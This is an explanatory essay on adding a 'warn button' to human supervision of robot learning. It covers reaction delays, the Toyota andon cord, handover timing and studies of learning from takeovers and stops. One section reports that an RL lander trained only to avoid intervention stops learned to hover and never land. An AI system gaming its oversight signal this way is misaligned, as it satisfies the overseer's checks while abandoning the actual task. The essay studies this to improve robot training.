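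People's lags vary, so a robot can't correct for them by subtracting a constant. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), people outside the laboratory reacted to a robot's errors after 18.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. Lags also differ from person to person. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, novice drivers took 3.58 seconds to respond to road hazards and experienced drivers took 1.32 seconds. Ignoring such lags can make human feedback worse than no feedback. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that human feedback could have a wholly negative effect on learning when the algorithm treated it as immediate. An algorithm that allowed for a random delay benefited from the feedback, even when its assumptions about the delay were somewhat wrong.

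Rough timing can therefore be useful if the training method allows for it. *ValueFormer*, a failure detector for a sandwich-making robot, learned from mistakes that annotators had marked and from the times of human takeovers. Its developers shifted the takeover times 1.5 seconds earlier and left out the ambiguous seconds before that. Adding the takeover times raised the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted from 35% to 95%, at the same rate of false alarms. The test counted takeovers as the mistakes, which favours a detector trained on takeovers. A warn button could provide a separate time for each case instead of the fixed 1.5 seconds.

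LfDI's grades describe how bad the situation had become when the expert took over, while a press records when the supervisor first became uneasy. Two supervisors could each press three seconds before taking over, even if one took over with the car slightly off centre and the other with it about to crash. LfDI would need changes to use a press, and it would probably still need the grade. But the press could help narrow down when the mistake happened. If the supervisor was right to worry, the trouble had started by the time of the press, so the search for its cause could leave out everything between the press and the takeover.

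Software might estimate how late a takeover was without asking the supervisor. In *TimelyDAgger*, a program compares the robot's last movement before a takeover with the expert's first movement after it. If the expert starts by undoing what the robot did, the program treats the takeover as late and asks for help earlier in future runs. This only works when the error is a movement the expert can reverse, so it would miss a late takeover if the robot was stuck.

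To test whether a live press is more accurate than hindsight, researchers would need an independent record of when the trouble began. Driving studies already use something similar. In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns*, each video has a hazard window, which opens when the hazard first emerges and closes when braking or swerving could no longer prevent a collision. Independent judges could mark the same kind of window in recordings of robots. Supervisors would press the button during the run and grade the run afterwards, and the researchers could then train one policy on the live presses and another on the later grades.

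## How would a warn button work?

No trial of a warn button has been published, so nobody can yet say how well one works or which version works best. But most of the parts exist. Researchers have built a robot system that responds to spoken warnings, and car factories have long had a cord that signals trouble without stopping the assembly line.

### Spoken warnings

*An Attention Transfer Model for Human-Assisted Failure Avoidance in Robot Manipulations* (2020) describes a system for spoken warnings called H2R-AT, short for human-to-robot attention transfer. When a person says that something looks wrong, the system works out which part of the scene they mean.

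One neural network turns the sentence into a list of numbers. Another divides the robot's current camera image into a grid of 196 squares and turns that into numbers too. The system compares the sentence with every square and gives more weight to those that match, then repeats the comparison with the weighted result to narrow its focus. The robot is then meant to choose the correction most likely to suit that part of the scene. The errors came in four types: a wrong action, pose, region or spatial relation.

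To test this, the researchers paid 252 people online to watch ten-second videos of a simulated arm serving water or picking up a defective gear, so nobody warned a robot live. The viewers described the error, suggested a correction and marked the area that had caught their attention. This produced about 12,000 reminders, half for training and half for testing. The system scored 73.68% for finding the right part of the scene, an average of how often its choices were right and how many of the right places it found. The abstract also reports 66.86% accuracy in avoiding grasping failures, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers measured this, and the conclusion gives 67.04%.

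The study shows that software can often work out what a warning refers to, but it doesn't show that people would give the warning in time. Vague sentences also made the system focus on the wrong place. A button press avoids that problem because it includes no description, but then the robot has no information about what is wrong.

More recent voice controls tend to halt the robot. In *HATS* (2026), where a person works with several robot arms, speech recognition runs throughout the task. The operator can name an assisting arm and say "pause", "retry" or "stop". Any valid command makes the assisting arms immediately suspend their next actions, so even "retry" interrupts them.

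### A cord that leaves the line running

Toyota's assembly workers have a cord that does much of what a warn button would do. The line usually keeps moving when a worker pulls it, though people often describe the cord as a way to stop the factory. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains that the pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light, while the line continues to the next fixed position, which marks the end of a work cycle. A team leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to come and help. If the worker and leader solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, it stops at the fixed position.

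The delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the workstations in step if the line does have to stop, according to a Toyota booklet described in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). An immediate stop would interrupt other workers halfway through a job, and the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* warns that this could lead to assembly mistakes.

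A robot could follow a similar rule. After a warning, it would continue to the next point where it can stop safely, and would stop there unless the supervisor had cancelled the warning. This would suit an arm that is about to put down one object and pick up another, but not the arm with the slipping mug, because the mug would fall before the arm reached the shelf, its next safe stopping point.

Pulling the cord also brings a second person, but someone who supervises a robot alone would be warning themselves. Pressing a button can help them only by making the equipment do something, creating a record, or changing their own behaviour. A team could split the work, with one person watching several robots and another taking over when a warning comes. The second person would need time to find the right robot and understand its situation. Someone would also have to be available to respond. Lean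 Blog describes a hospital whose "stop the line" reports went to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

### From press to takeover

If the supervisor of the mug-carrying arm presses a warn button, the controller should confirm the press with a click, a light or a short vibration, because the robot keeps moving and its motion may not show that the press has registered. The woman who stopped the robot arm in *Somatic Safety* reported thinking that she hadn't pressed her button properly, even though it cut the power.

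The system records the time of the press. If the supervisor is watching by video link, the system should also record which frame was on the screen. If the video is delayed by half a second, a press one second after the robot's error comes only half a second after the error appeared on the screen.

The robot's response could take several forms:

- *Nothing.* The policy runs exactly as it would have without the press.
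- *Slow down.* The robot continues under its policy at a lower speed.
- *Save its state.* The system keeps the recent camera images and the positions of the arm.
- *Prepare the handover.* The hand controller lines up with the robot, so that the supervisor can start steering immediately.

The warning ends when the supervisor takes over. If the mug settles in the gripper, the supervisor can cancel the warning with a second press, or it can expire after a few seconds. Expiry matters most when the warning has slowed the robot, because people forget to undo such changes. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off automatic braking when cars cut in from a slip road and sometimes fail to switch it on again. He proposes a button that suspends automatic braking for a set time, after which the system restores it and signals that it has done so.

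The log should record how each warning ended, because a press followed by a rescue means something different from one followed by a cancellation. *Physical AI* recommends linking the warning, takeover, correction, recovery and outcome in a single chain of events.

If the robot does nothing in response to a press, the arm moves as it would have without a warning, and the mug slips at the same moment unless the supervisor takes over. The press can help save the mug only by making the supervisor more ready to do so, perhaps by prompting them to move a thumb to the trigger, look more closely at the grip and decide where to move the arm. The recorded time of the press might also help with later training.

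A warn button could save the robot's state, but this adds less when the system already records recent observations. The system that Ingelhag and colleagues built keeps a rolling record of them while the policy runs, and saves it whenever the operator takes over. A warn button would still help if the trouble began so early that the record of it would otherwise be overwritten before the operator took over. The robot could also return to a saved arm position, though moving the arm back wouldn't put a slipped mug back in the gripper.

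Preparing the handover helps more with some hand controllers than with others. Some robot arms have a leader arm, a similar arm that the supervisor moves by hand and the robot copies. If the two arms are in different positions when the supervisor takes over, the robot may jump. *ROVE* cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at takeover caused abrupt changes of gesture and worse performance afterwards.

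The documentation for LeRobot, an open-source software library for robot learning, describes a takeover that begins with a pause. When the supervisor sees that a failure is imminent, they pause the policy, for example with a foot pedal. Motors then move the leader arm to match the robot's position. A second input frees the leader arm and gives the supervisor control. A warn button could start the same alignment while the robot is still moving, but the leader arm would then have to keep following the robot until the takeover.

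*AutoIntervene* keeps the leader arms aligned with the robot's arms by sending both the same commands while the policy is in control, so the operator can start correcting without repositioning anything. For takeovers, *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) used a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the user pushes or twists to move the robot relative to its current position. A SpaceMouse needs no alignment either. With either device, a warn button could still help the supervisor get ready, but it would save no setup time.

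### The mug example with times

The following times are invented, and start when the arm begins its task.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.0 s | The gripper closes on the rim of the mug |
| 5.0 s | The supervisor notices the mug slipping |
| 5.3 s | The supervisor presses the warn button |
| 6.5 s | The supervisor decides to take over and squeezes the trigger |
| 7.0 s | The mug leaves the gripper |

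Suppose the handover takes 0.8 seconds if nobody has prepared for it and 0.2 seconds if the controller and the supervisor are ready. Without a warning, the supervisor gets control at 7.3 seconds, when the mug has been falling for 0.3 seconds. With a warning, they get control at 6.7 seconds, 0.3 seconds before the mug starts to fall. That may be enough time to tighten the grip, but probably not to lower the mug to the table.

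The handover is shorter, but the intervention delay is 2.5 seconds in both cases because the supervisor squeezes the trigger at the same moment. The preparation must finish in the 1.2 seconds between the press and the squeeze. If the leader arm needs two seconds to line up, it won't be ready.

The 0.6 seconds saved on the handover determine whether the supervisor gets control in time only if the mug would have fallen between 6.7 and 7.3 seconds. If it fell at 6.6 seconds, the supervisor would be too late even with the warning, and if it fell at 8.0, they would have control in time without it. If the fall were equally likely at any moment in the six seconds after the decision to take over, preparation would make this difference in one run out of ten. A warn button that only prepares the handover would therefore help most in tasks where failures develop quickly but leave just enough time to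 act.

Slowing the robot could give the supervisor more time. If the arm drops to half speed at 5.3 seconds, the movement it would have made in the 1.7 seconds before the mug fell takes 3.4 seconds. If the mug slips because the arm is moving, it would fall at 8.7 seconds, and even an unprepared supervisor would have 1.4 seconds to correct the grip. But if the mug is sliding under its own weight, it will fall at 7.0 seconds however slowly the arm moves.

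| Supervisor's choice | Gets control at | Time left to save the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over at 6.5 s with no warning | 7.3 s | None |
| Warns at 5.3 s to prepare the handover, takes over at 6.5 s | 6.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Warns at 5.3 s to halve the arm's speed, takes over at 6.5 s unprepared | 7.3 s | 1.4 s if the arm's motion causes the slip, otherwise none |
| Takes over at 5.3 s with no warning | 6.1 s | 0.9 s |

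The last row shows that an early takeover is better for this mug than an early warning that only prepares the handover. The warning is useful only if the supervisor wouldn't have taken over that early.

### Why a warning might come sooner than a takeover

A simple calculation shows why a cheaper signal could come sooner. Suppose that the supervisor thinks the run will fail with probability p if they do nothing, and that a failure would cost L. They can prevent the failure by acting, which costs c. Waiting has an expected cost of pL, so acting is worthwhile when

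pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

The threshold c/L falls as the cost of acting falls. If the supervisor gradually becomes more worried, p passes a low threshold before a high one, so they take the lower-cost action first. The cost c plays much the same role here as in Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula for takeovers.

We can choose numbers that reproduce the mug timeline. Suppose the penalty is 10 for losing the mug, 3 for taking over and 0.6 for pressing the button. The thresholds are then 30% for a takeover and 6% for a press. Suppose also that the supervisor notices the slip at 5.0 seconds, and that their estimate of p starts at zero and rises by 20 percentage points a second. It then reaches 6% at 5.3 seconds and 30% at 6.5 seconds.

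This calculation is too generous to the warn button, because it assumes that a press prevents the failure. In reality a press only improves the chance of preventing it. If it prevents a fraction g of the failures that would otherwise happen, its expected benefit is gpL, and it is worthwhile when

p > c/(gL).

If g is 0.5, the threshold for pressing rises from 6% to 12%, which the supervisor reaches at 5.6 seconds. If g is 0.2, the threshold is 30%, the same as for a takeover, so the supervisor would no longer warn before taking over. A supervisor who reasoned this way would have no reason to press a button that did even less, unless they also valued the recorded time for training. The button therefore needs to be easy to press, and people also need to believe that pressing it does something.

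A warn button that slows the robot could raise g, but it would also raise c, since every unnecessary warning would then waste some time. The larger effect would determine whether people press it sooner or later than one that doesn't change the robot's speed.

The difference in thresholds also helps only if the supervisor's worry grows gradually. If the mug looks secure until it suddenly drops, p passes both thresholds at once. People may not weigh costs this carefully, but Herrmann argues that they tend to avoid emergency stop buttons because the interruption is costly and the restart slow, and that they prefer to let the process run.

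Distrust of managers can also discourage people from giving warnings. Lean Blog cites a 2007 BBC story about two American car plants with similar cords. Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled theirs about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The plants surely differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that Ford had a thousand times fewer problems. If managers treat each warning about a robot as a mistake by the supervisor, even a button that is easy to press may go unused.

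### Design choices

A warn button could respond to a tap or require the supervisor to hold it down. A tap is quicker and leaves the hand free, but the supervisor has to tap again to cancel the warning. Holding the button makes the warning last as long as the supervisor is worried, so the system also gets an end time, but the supervisor has to keep pressing while getting ready to take over.

With the smartphone controller built by Mandlekar and colleagues, the user taps one button to pause or resume the robot and holds another to steer it. A warning could also use a tap. Another option is a two-stage trigger, like the shutter button on a camera. A half-press would give the warning and a full press would take control of the robot, so the supervisor wouldn't have to move a finger from one button to another.

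Accidental presses matter less for a warn button than for a stop button. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes that stopping a medical robot unintentionally would interrupt the examination and might worry the patient. Its suggestions include a guarded button, one that the user must press and hold, and explicit confirmation before the robot resumes. These precautions would slow down a warning, and an accidental warning does little harm if the robot doesn't change speed, so a plain, unguarded button seems better in that case. A warn button that slows the robot may need more protection.

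A button with several levels could separate mild unease from an expected takeover. The robot might only record the time at the first level and slow down at the second. But the supervisor would have to choose a level while watching the mug slip. Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they require, and he puts even short commands such as "slow down" above a simple pause. He bases the ranking on a theory of how people plan their actions and hasn't tested it in experiments. It is still a reason to start with one level and ask for further detail afterwards, as Zhu and colleagues did with their grades.

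Slowing is the hardest choice, because it changes the task. A robot that slows while pouring may spill, and one catching up with a moving conveyor may miss its target. A policy that learned from demonstrations at normal speed may also do worse at half speed if its decisions depend on how things move. For careful work with objects that stay put, such as stacking blocks, slowing is probably safe and gives the supervisor more time to judge.

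Designers also have to decide how to allow for reaction time. In the mug example, the press comes 1.3 seconds after the error. Subtracting the fixed shift of 1.5 seconds from *ValueFormer* from the takeover time of 6.5 seconds would place the start of the trouble at 5.0 seconds, one second after the bad grip. Subtracting it from the press time of 5.3 seconds would give 3.8 seconds, which is slightly early but includes the whole error.

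The press does better here only because the invented supervisor happens to react at about the right speed. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) gives another example of how widely reaction times vary. Its five participants reacted, on average, 0.02 seconds before the coded start of the robot's error, but the standard deviation was 2.21 seconds. Going by the average, we would subtract nothing, but if the reaction times were roughly normally distributed, about a third would be more than two seconds from that average. These were facial reactions, which may come sooner than a deliberate press.

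The system should store the original time of each press and correct for the supervisor's delay later. Researchers could estimate each supervisor's usual delay by planting a few errors at known times. They could then mark a range, rather than a single moment, in which the trouble probably began.

### Compared with stop, pause and takeover

How a warn button compares with an emergency stop depends partly on how the machine stops. IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop, numbered 0 to 2.

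| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Without control | Cut immediately |
| 1 | Under control | Cut after the machine has stopped |
| 2 | Under control | Left on |

*Physical AI* explains that the 2016 edition generally requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. The edition allows exceptions when keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the system checks that the machine stays still. An ordinary pause resembles category 2 because the motors hold the arm in place, but a pause command in research software doesn't necessarily meet the standard.

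Any of these stops can cause trouble. Cutting the power may make an arm drop what it is carrying. A walking robot can fall even with its motors on. For part of each stride, its weight is ahead of the foot on the ground, so it tips over if its joints freeze before the other foot lands. A warn button would let the robot finish its step. After a warning, the robot shouldn't simply make the same movements at half speed, because its foot would land too late. It would need a slower way of walking that keeps it balanced.

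A warn button can't safely replace an emergency stop. If the arm is about to hit someone, the supervisor needs to stop it, and a warning would leave it moving. The two controls should look and feel different and sit apart, so that nobody presses the wrong one in a hurry. The emergency stop should still work if the policy or the software that handles warnings has crashed.

Pausing is a closer alternative to a warn button. It gives the supervisor unlimited time to think and line up the controller, as long as nothing else moves in the meantime. In the LeRobot procedure, pausing does all the preparation that a warn button would start. For an arm that has missed its target and is holding a block in mid-air, pausing seems at least as good as warning. A warn button has an advantage when stopping would disturb the task, or when people put off pausing because they don't want to interrupt a run that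 may still succeed.

Taking over directly gives the supervisor control soonest, if they are willing to do it. Some systems instead let the person correct the robot while its policy keeps running. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes one, CR-DAgger, in which the operator makes continuous small adjustments that the system adds to the policy's movements. Like a warning, this doesn't interrupt the robot, but the operator must know which way to push, and the supervisor in the mug example may only know that the grip looks wrong.

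A warning may also come too late for any handover. *Physical AI* says that a robot needs a safe way to wait if the handover will take longer than the time left. At 6.5 seconds, the mug has half a second left, but an unprepared handover takes 0.8 seconds. A warning at 5.3 seconds could instead make the robot start lowering the mug towards the table immediately. That warning would change the robot's task as well as its speed, and a button press alone wouldn't indicate that lowering the mug was the right action.

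## What can a robot learn from a warning?

Pressing a warn button marks a moment, but it doesn't identify the action that caused the trouble or give the robot a correct action to copy.

Researchers have faced much the same problem with takeovers and emergency stops, and have found several ways for robots to learn from when these happen. The robots learned from people or programs that took control or ended the run, so any conclusion about warnings is an inference.

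### Which steps were bad?

Suppose the mug-carrying arm makes ten decisions before the supervisor takes over. In steps 1 to 3, it reaches for the mug. In steps 4 and 5, it makes the mistake of lining up with the rim and closing the gripper on it. In steps 6 to 10, it lifts the mug. The supervisor presses the warn button after step 8 and takes over after step 10.

The simplest way to use a button press is to mark a fixed number of steps before it as bad. That number determines which actions count as bad.

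| Steps marked bad | Mistaken steps included | Other steps included |
|---|---|---|
| 2 before the press (7–8) | 0 of 2 | 2 |
| 5 before the press (4–8) | 2 of 2 | 3 |
| 8 before the press (1–8) | 2 of 2 | 6 |
| 5 before the takeover (6–10) | 0 of 2 | 5 |
| 7 before the takeover (4–10) | 2 of 2 | 5 |

With the shortest window, the lifting counts as bad and the grip counts as fine. With a window of eight steps before the press, even reaching for the mug counts as bad. The press is better than the takeover here because a window that reaches back to the bad grip includes three other steps instead of five. But nobody would know in advance that five steps was the right window length, and the supervisor might press sooner or later on the next run.

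The lifting steps are hard to classify because lifting is right when the gripper holds the mug by its body and wrong when it holds the rim. Marking these steps as bad may teach the policy not to lift a badly held mug if it can distinguish the two grips in its camera images, but otherwise it may learn not to lift mugs at all.

LfDI does not use a fixed window, but the supervisor has to grade every intervention. Older methods use a fixed window and differ in how they treat the steps inside it.

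### Treating silence as approval

In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) used the whole run to train the robot, including the parts when the expert did nothing. If the expert leaves the robot alone, its actions count as good enough, even if the expert would have acted differently. If the expert takes over, the robot's last steps before the takeover count as bad, and the expert's own actions become examples to copy.

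The robot learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and picks the action with the lowest cost. (In Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, Q was a value, so higher was better.) Training tries to satisfy three conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps that count as good enough.
- Q(s, a) > B for steps that count as bad.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for steps where the expert chose a, with a′ standing for every other action available.

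B is a dividing line, which the researchers set to zero. A good-enough step with a cost of 0.4 is above the line and adds a penalty of 0.4. If its cost is −1, it adds no penalty, and lowering the cost further brings no benefit in training. The robot can therefore learn from a rough division into acceptable and unacceptable actions, without an exact rating for each one.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that planned 15 steps ahead. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They chose this number to match how far ahead the car planned, rather than the expert's reaction time, because the car usually began planning its way into trouble well before the expert could react.

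In simulation, the car learned from fewer samples than with DAgger, HG-DAgger or plain copying. The results were more mixed on the real car, which had to turn a sharp corner.

| Method | Expert samples needed to avoid collisions | Total samples needed | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

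HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner, but its car wove from side to side. Most of its training data showed the expert swerving out of trouble. Expert Intervention Learning also used the smooth driving in which the expert had not intervened, and its final steering was nearly as smooth as the human driver's.

Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily a simulated expert took over. The car did best when the expert was moderately strict. A very strict expert kept it from making mistakes and so from reaching varied situations, while a very lax one corrected it too little. In another simulation, where the expert program judged similar-looking states very differently, the car learned quickly at first, but its performance then levelled off. The researchers suggest that a human novice might have the same effect.

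A warn button could reduce the harm from a strict supervisor, since the robot keeps control after an early press and can still make its mistake. It wouldn't make supervisors more consistent, but it might make their silence more informative, because a supervisor who notices a problem would probably press an easy button but may wait to see what happens before taking over. Silence is poor evidence in either case if the supervisor has looked away.

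### Leaving out the steps before a takeover

Marking steps as bad can do harm if some of them were fine. *Robot Learning on the Job* describes a more cautious system called Sirius, which leaves the steps before a takeover out of the robot's training. Sirius sorts the data into four categories: full demonstrations, interventions, the steps just before interventions, and everything else the robot did by itself. The robot then learns by imitation, but each example gets a weight

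w = P\*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of category c in the recorded data and P\*(c) is the share that the researchers want it to have in training. They set P\* to one half for interventions and to zero for the steps before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other steps make up the rest.

Suppose the recordings are 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% steps before interventions and 65% other robot steps. Each intervention step gets a weight of 5, each demonstration step 1, and each step before an intervention 0. The other robot steps go from 65% of the recordings to 30% of the training, so each gets a weight of about 0.46.

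The window is again 15 steps, but here because the operator took about two seconds to react, during which the robot took roughly 15 actions.

The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated and two physical tasks, such as fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. After three rounds of training, its policies had the highest success rates in all four. The researchers report that Sirius improved on earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the physical robot. In a further simulated test, policies succeeded more often when the researchers left out the steps before interventions than when they treated them like any other robot steps.

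Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards instead of copying, produced worse policies than Sirius from the same data. The researchers set a penalty of 0.25 for each step before an intervention, a reward of 0.25 for each intervention step and a reward of 1 for finishing the task. The operator had rescued every run, so the recordings contained no final failures, and the researchers think this made it hard to learn which actions were valuable. Only one operator supervised each task, so it is unclear how well the 15-step window suits other people.

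If Sirius used warnings in the same way, a false alarm would make it lose a few seconds of good data, whereas in Expert Intervention Learning the same false alarm would mark good actions as bad. But Sirius draws half of its training from interventions, and a warning without a takeover gives it no intervention to learn from.

Unlike a takeover, a warning leaves the robot moving, so the recording can show whether it recovers without help. If the mug settles in the gripper and the supervisor cancels the warning, the steps after the press might be a useful example of the robot recovering on its own.

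### Predicting when a person would step in

Software can also learn to recognise trouble from the steps before an intervention. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, added a monitor that does this to Sirius. It includes a classifier that learns from past interventions to sort the robot's states. States just before an intervention count as failures, states during one form their own category, and the rest count as normal.

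A person often rescues the robot in states that look much like the robot's failures, and Liu and colleagues found that separating these states from failures made the classifier more accurate. The classifier can also learn what failure looks like without the robot ever failing, which matters when a failure would break something.

While the robot works, another network makes 200 randomly varied predictions of the next ten steps. The monitor signals a person to watch if the predicted states are unlike those in the original demonstrations, or if the classifier repeatedly predicts a failure. Liu and colleagues compared the monitor with ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that also determines when to request help.

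| Task | ThriftyDAgger, third round | Monitor, third round |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 88.1% | 100.0% |
| Threading (simulated) | 77.5% | 98.7% |
| Coffee pod packing (physical) | 57.5% | 92.5% |
| Gear assembly (physical) | 70.0% | 82.9% |

These success rates measure the robot and the person together, so they show that the monitor's requests for help came at useful moments, but not how well the robot had learned to work alone. Presses on a warn button could give the classifier earlier examples of trouble, but it would then learn to predict when people worry, which may differ from when the robot fails.

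The monitor uses its prediction to call a person, but Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, used a similar prediction to change the robot's behaviour. Their system, WHIRL, trains a robot arm with a 16-joint hand. An operator watches and presses a foot pedal to take over, then steers the arm with a desktop controller and the fingers with a glove.

The robot starts with a policy trained to copy 15 to 30 demonstrations. This policy stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains a second network, the actor, to add small corrections to the policy's movements. A third network, the critic, estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimates.

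WHIRL adds a world model, which predicts what will happen one step after a given action:

- *The next state.* Five networks each make a prediction, and their disagreement, u, measures the model's uncertainty.
- *r̂*, the reward, which depends mainly on whether the task succeeds.
- *d̂*, the probability that the run will end, for example because the hand drops the object.
- *p̂*, the probability that the operator will be in control.

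The actor also learns to prefer actions with a high score on

J = r̂ − d̂ − 0.4p̂ − u.

Suppose two finger movements look equally good except that the estimated probability of the operator taking over, p̂, is 0.7 after one and 0.1 after the other. The riskier movement scores 0.24 lower, so training pushes the actor towards the other one. Training gives this score less influence when the five networks disagree strongly.

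Yin and colleagues deliberately kept p̂ out of the critic because a takeover depends on the operator's habits and attention as well as on real danger. If a takeover counted as a loss of reward, the critic would pass that loss back to all the earlier actions that led to it. The researchers warn that the robot could then become too cautious and avoid even harmless movements towards an object. Because only the actor uses p̂, the operator's habits can influence the robot's choices without changing its estimate of how well the task is going.

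WHIRL was tested against a version that also learned from takeovers but had no world model. During these tests, the operator could stop the robot in an emergency but could not correct it.

| Task | Without world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a Lego object | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up and place | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull open a drawer | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
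| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

WHIRL did better on every task, though the evidence is weaker for the two drawer tasks, where one-sided tests gave p-values of about 0.08 and 0.09. The operator also had less to do during training. By the end of training on the simple drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of the robot's recent steps, compared with 11.3% without the world model.

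To test whether the takeover prediction itself helped, the researchers kept the world model but removed p̂ from the actor's score. The robot then took longer to stop needing help on the two tasks tested. It took longest without a world model, so the other predictions helped too. This test measured the operator's workload, so we can't tell how much of the higher success rate came from predicting takeovers.

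Each method had only one training run per task, and the only operator knew which method was running. A more cautious operator would produce different labels, and the researchers expect the system might then need recalibrating.

WHIRL also predicts a takeover only one decision ahead, which is a twentieth of a second because the arm makes 20 decisions a second. The operator was told to press the pedal when the robot was about to leave its workspace, or when it had dropped the object or visibly lost its grip, and not to make preemptive corrections. With a warn button, the operator could flag trouble well before then, and the same kind of model could learn to predict those presses. Whether this would help the robot depends on how often something is really wrong when the operator presses early.

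### Avoiding the stops and the task

An emergency stop, like a warning, doesn't show the robot what to do instead. Spencer and colleagues proved that their method can learn from stops alone. Given enough rounds, it finds a policy that is nearly as good at avoiding stops as any it could have learned from the same data. But a car that never leaves its parking space might also avoid stops, and the proof covers only whether the expert would intervene.

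*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this problem in Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft must land safely. A program stopped the run whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, an existing method that trains a policy only to avoid interventions, learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground, so the craft didn't land.

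The feedback gave the robot no reason to land. Each stop earned a reward of −1 and everything else earned 0, so hovering scored as well as a gentle landing. Stops rule out some behaviour, but they don't identify which of the remaining policies completes the task.

Pronovost and colleagues describe this geometrically, representing each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Together, the possible policies form a many-sided solid, and those with the fewest interventions form one of its faces, which may be as small as a single corner. If the expert stops every action that differs from the best one, the face contains only the best policy. If the expert stops only one bad action, the face is large and contains many policies that are useless for the task.

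Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), chooses among these policies by staying close to a prior policy that already knows something about the task. The prior could come from copying demonstrations. RIFT looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω D_KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)) ) ], summed over all steps t.

- *E* means the average over possible runs.
- *φ(s_t, a_t)* is the probability that the expert stops the robot after action a_t in state s_t.
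- *π₀* is the prior policy.
- *D_KL* measures how far the new policy's choice of actions in a state departs from the prior's. It is zero if they are the same.
- *ω* sets how much such departures cost.
- *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less.

Suppose that near the ground, the prior descends gently 90% of the time and hovers 10% of the time, and that neither leads to a stop. A policy that keeps these proportions incurs no penalty. One that always hovers has a D_KL of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, at each step. If ω is 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the total penalty for hovering forever is 0.23. This is enough to make landing the better choice, but less than the penalty for one immediate stop. The prior therefore breaks ties between policies that avoid stops equally well, without encouraging the robot to accept a stop.

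The prior has to contain some knowledge of the task. To check this, Pronovost and colleagues built a prior that had learned only to avoid interventions. It landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

### Late, missing and unnecessary stops

Pronovost and colleagues also held back each stop by a fixed number of steps, to imitate human delay. The table shows the share of landings that succeeded after training.

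| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

When a stop comes long after an error, the penalty falls on actions that had little to do with the error. RLIF learns only from this penalty, while RIFT also has the prior to guide it. In these experiments, however, a program issued the stops after a fixed delay, whereas a person's delay varies.

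RIFT also worked despite unreliable stops. When the program missed 99% of the times it should have stopped the craft, RIFT still landed 95% of the time, compared with 20% for RLIF. False alarms did more damage because they ended runs before the robot could learn from the rest. RIFT's success rate fell to 91% when false alarms interrupted about 90% of good runs, and to 61%, about the same as RLIF's, when they interrupted 99%. A false warning would probably do less of this damage, since the robot carries on and the recording continues.

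Stops also make training harder. If the software treats a stop as the natural end of the run, the robot can learn to avoid stops even when they carry no penalty, because a longer run gives it more chances to earn reward. In one test that treated stops this way, the success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues instead treated each stop as an interruption and had the critic, the part of the software that predicts future reward, estimate what would have followed. A warning leaves the run going, so the software wouldn't need that estimate.

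An overcautious rule doesn't always prevent a robot from learning the task. In another test, the program also stopped descents at speeds that the expert policy used, but it left a way to land without being stopped. RLIF again avoided the ground, while RIFT learned to come down more slowly than either the expert or the prior. If its first attempt failed, RIFT sometimes circled round and tried again.

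### If warnings were the only feedback

Warnings may come earlier than takeovers, but they are vaguer because they don't show the robot what to do instead. A robot trained only to avoid warnings might therefore learn to avoid the task, as the lander did. This is an inference from experiments with simulated stops, and what a robot learns from real warnings could depend on why people press the button.

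Early warnings could teach the robot more than late stops if supervisors press at small but real mistakes. In the simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, stops from a stricter expert ruled out more bad policies. Warnings are more likely to mislead the robot if supervisors press because part of the task is risky, even when the robot is doing it well.

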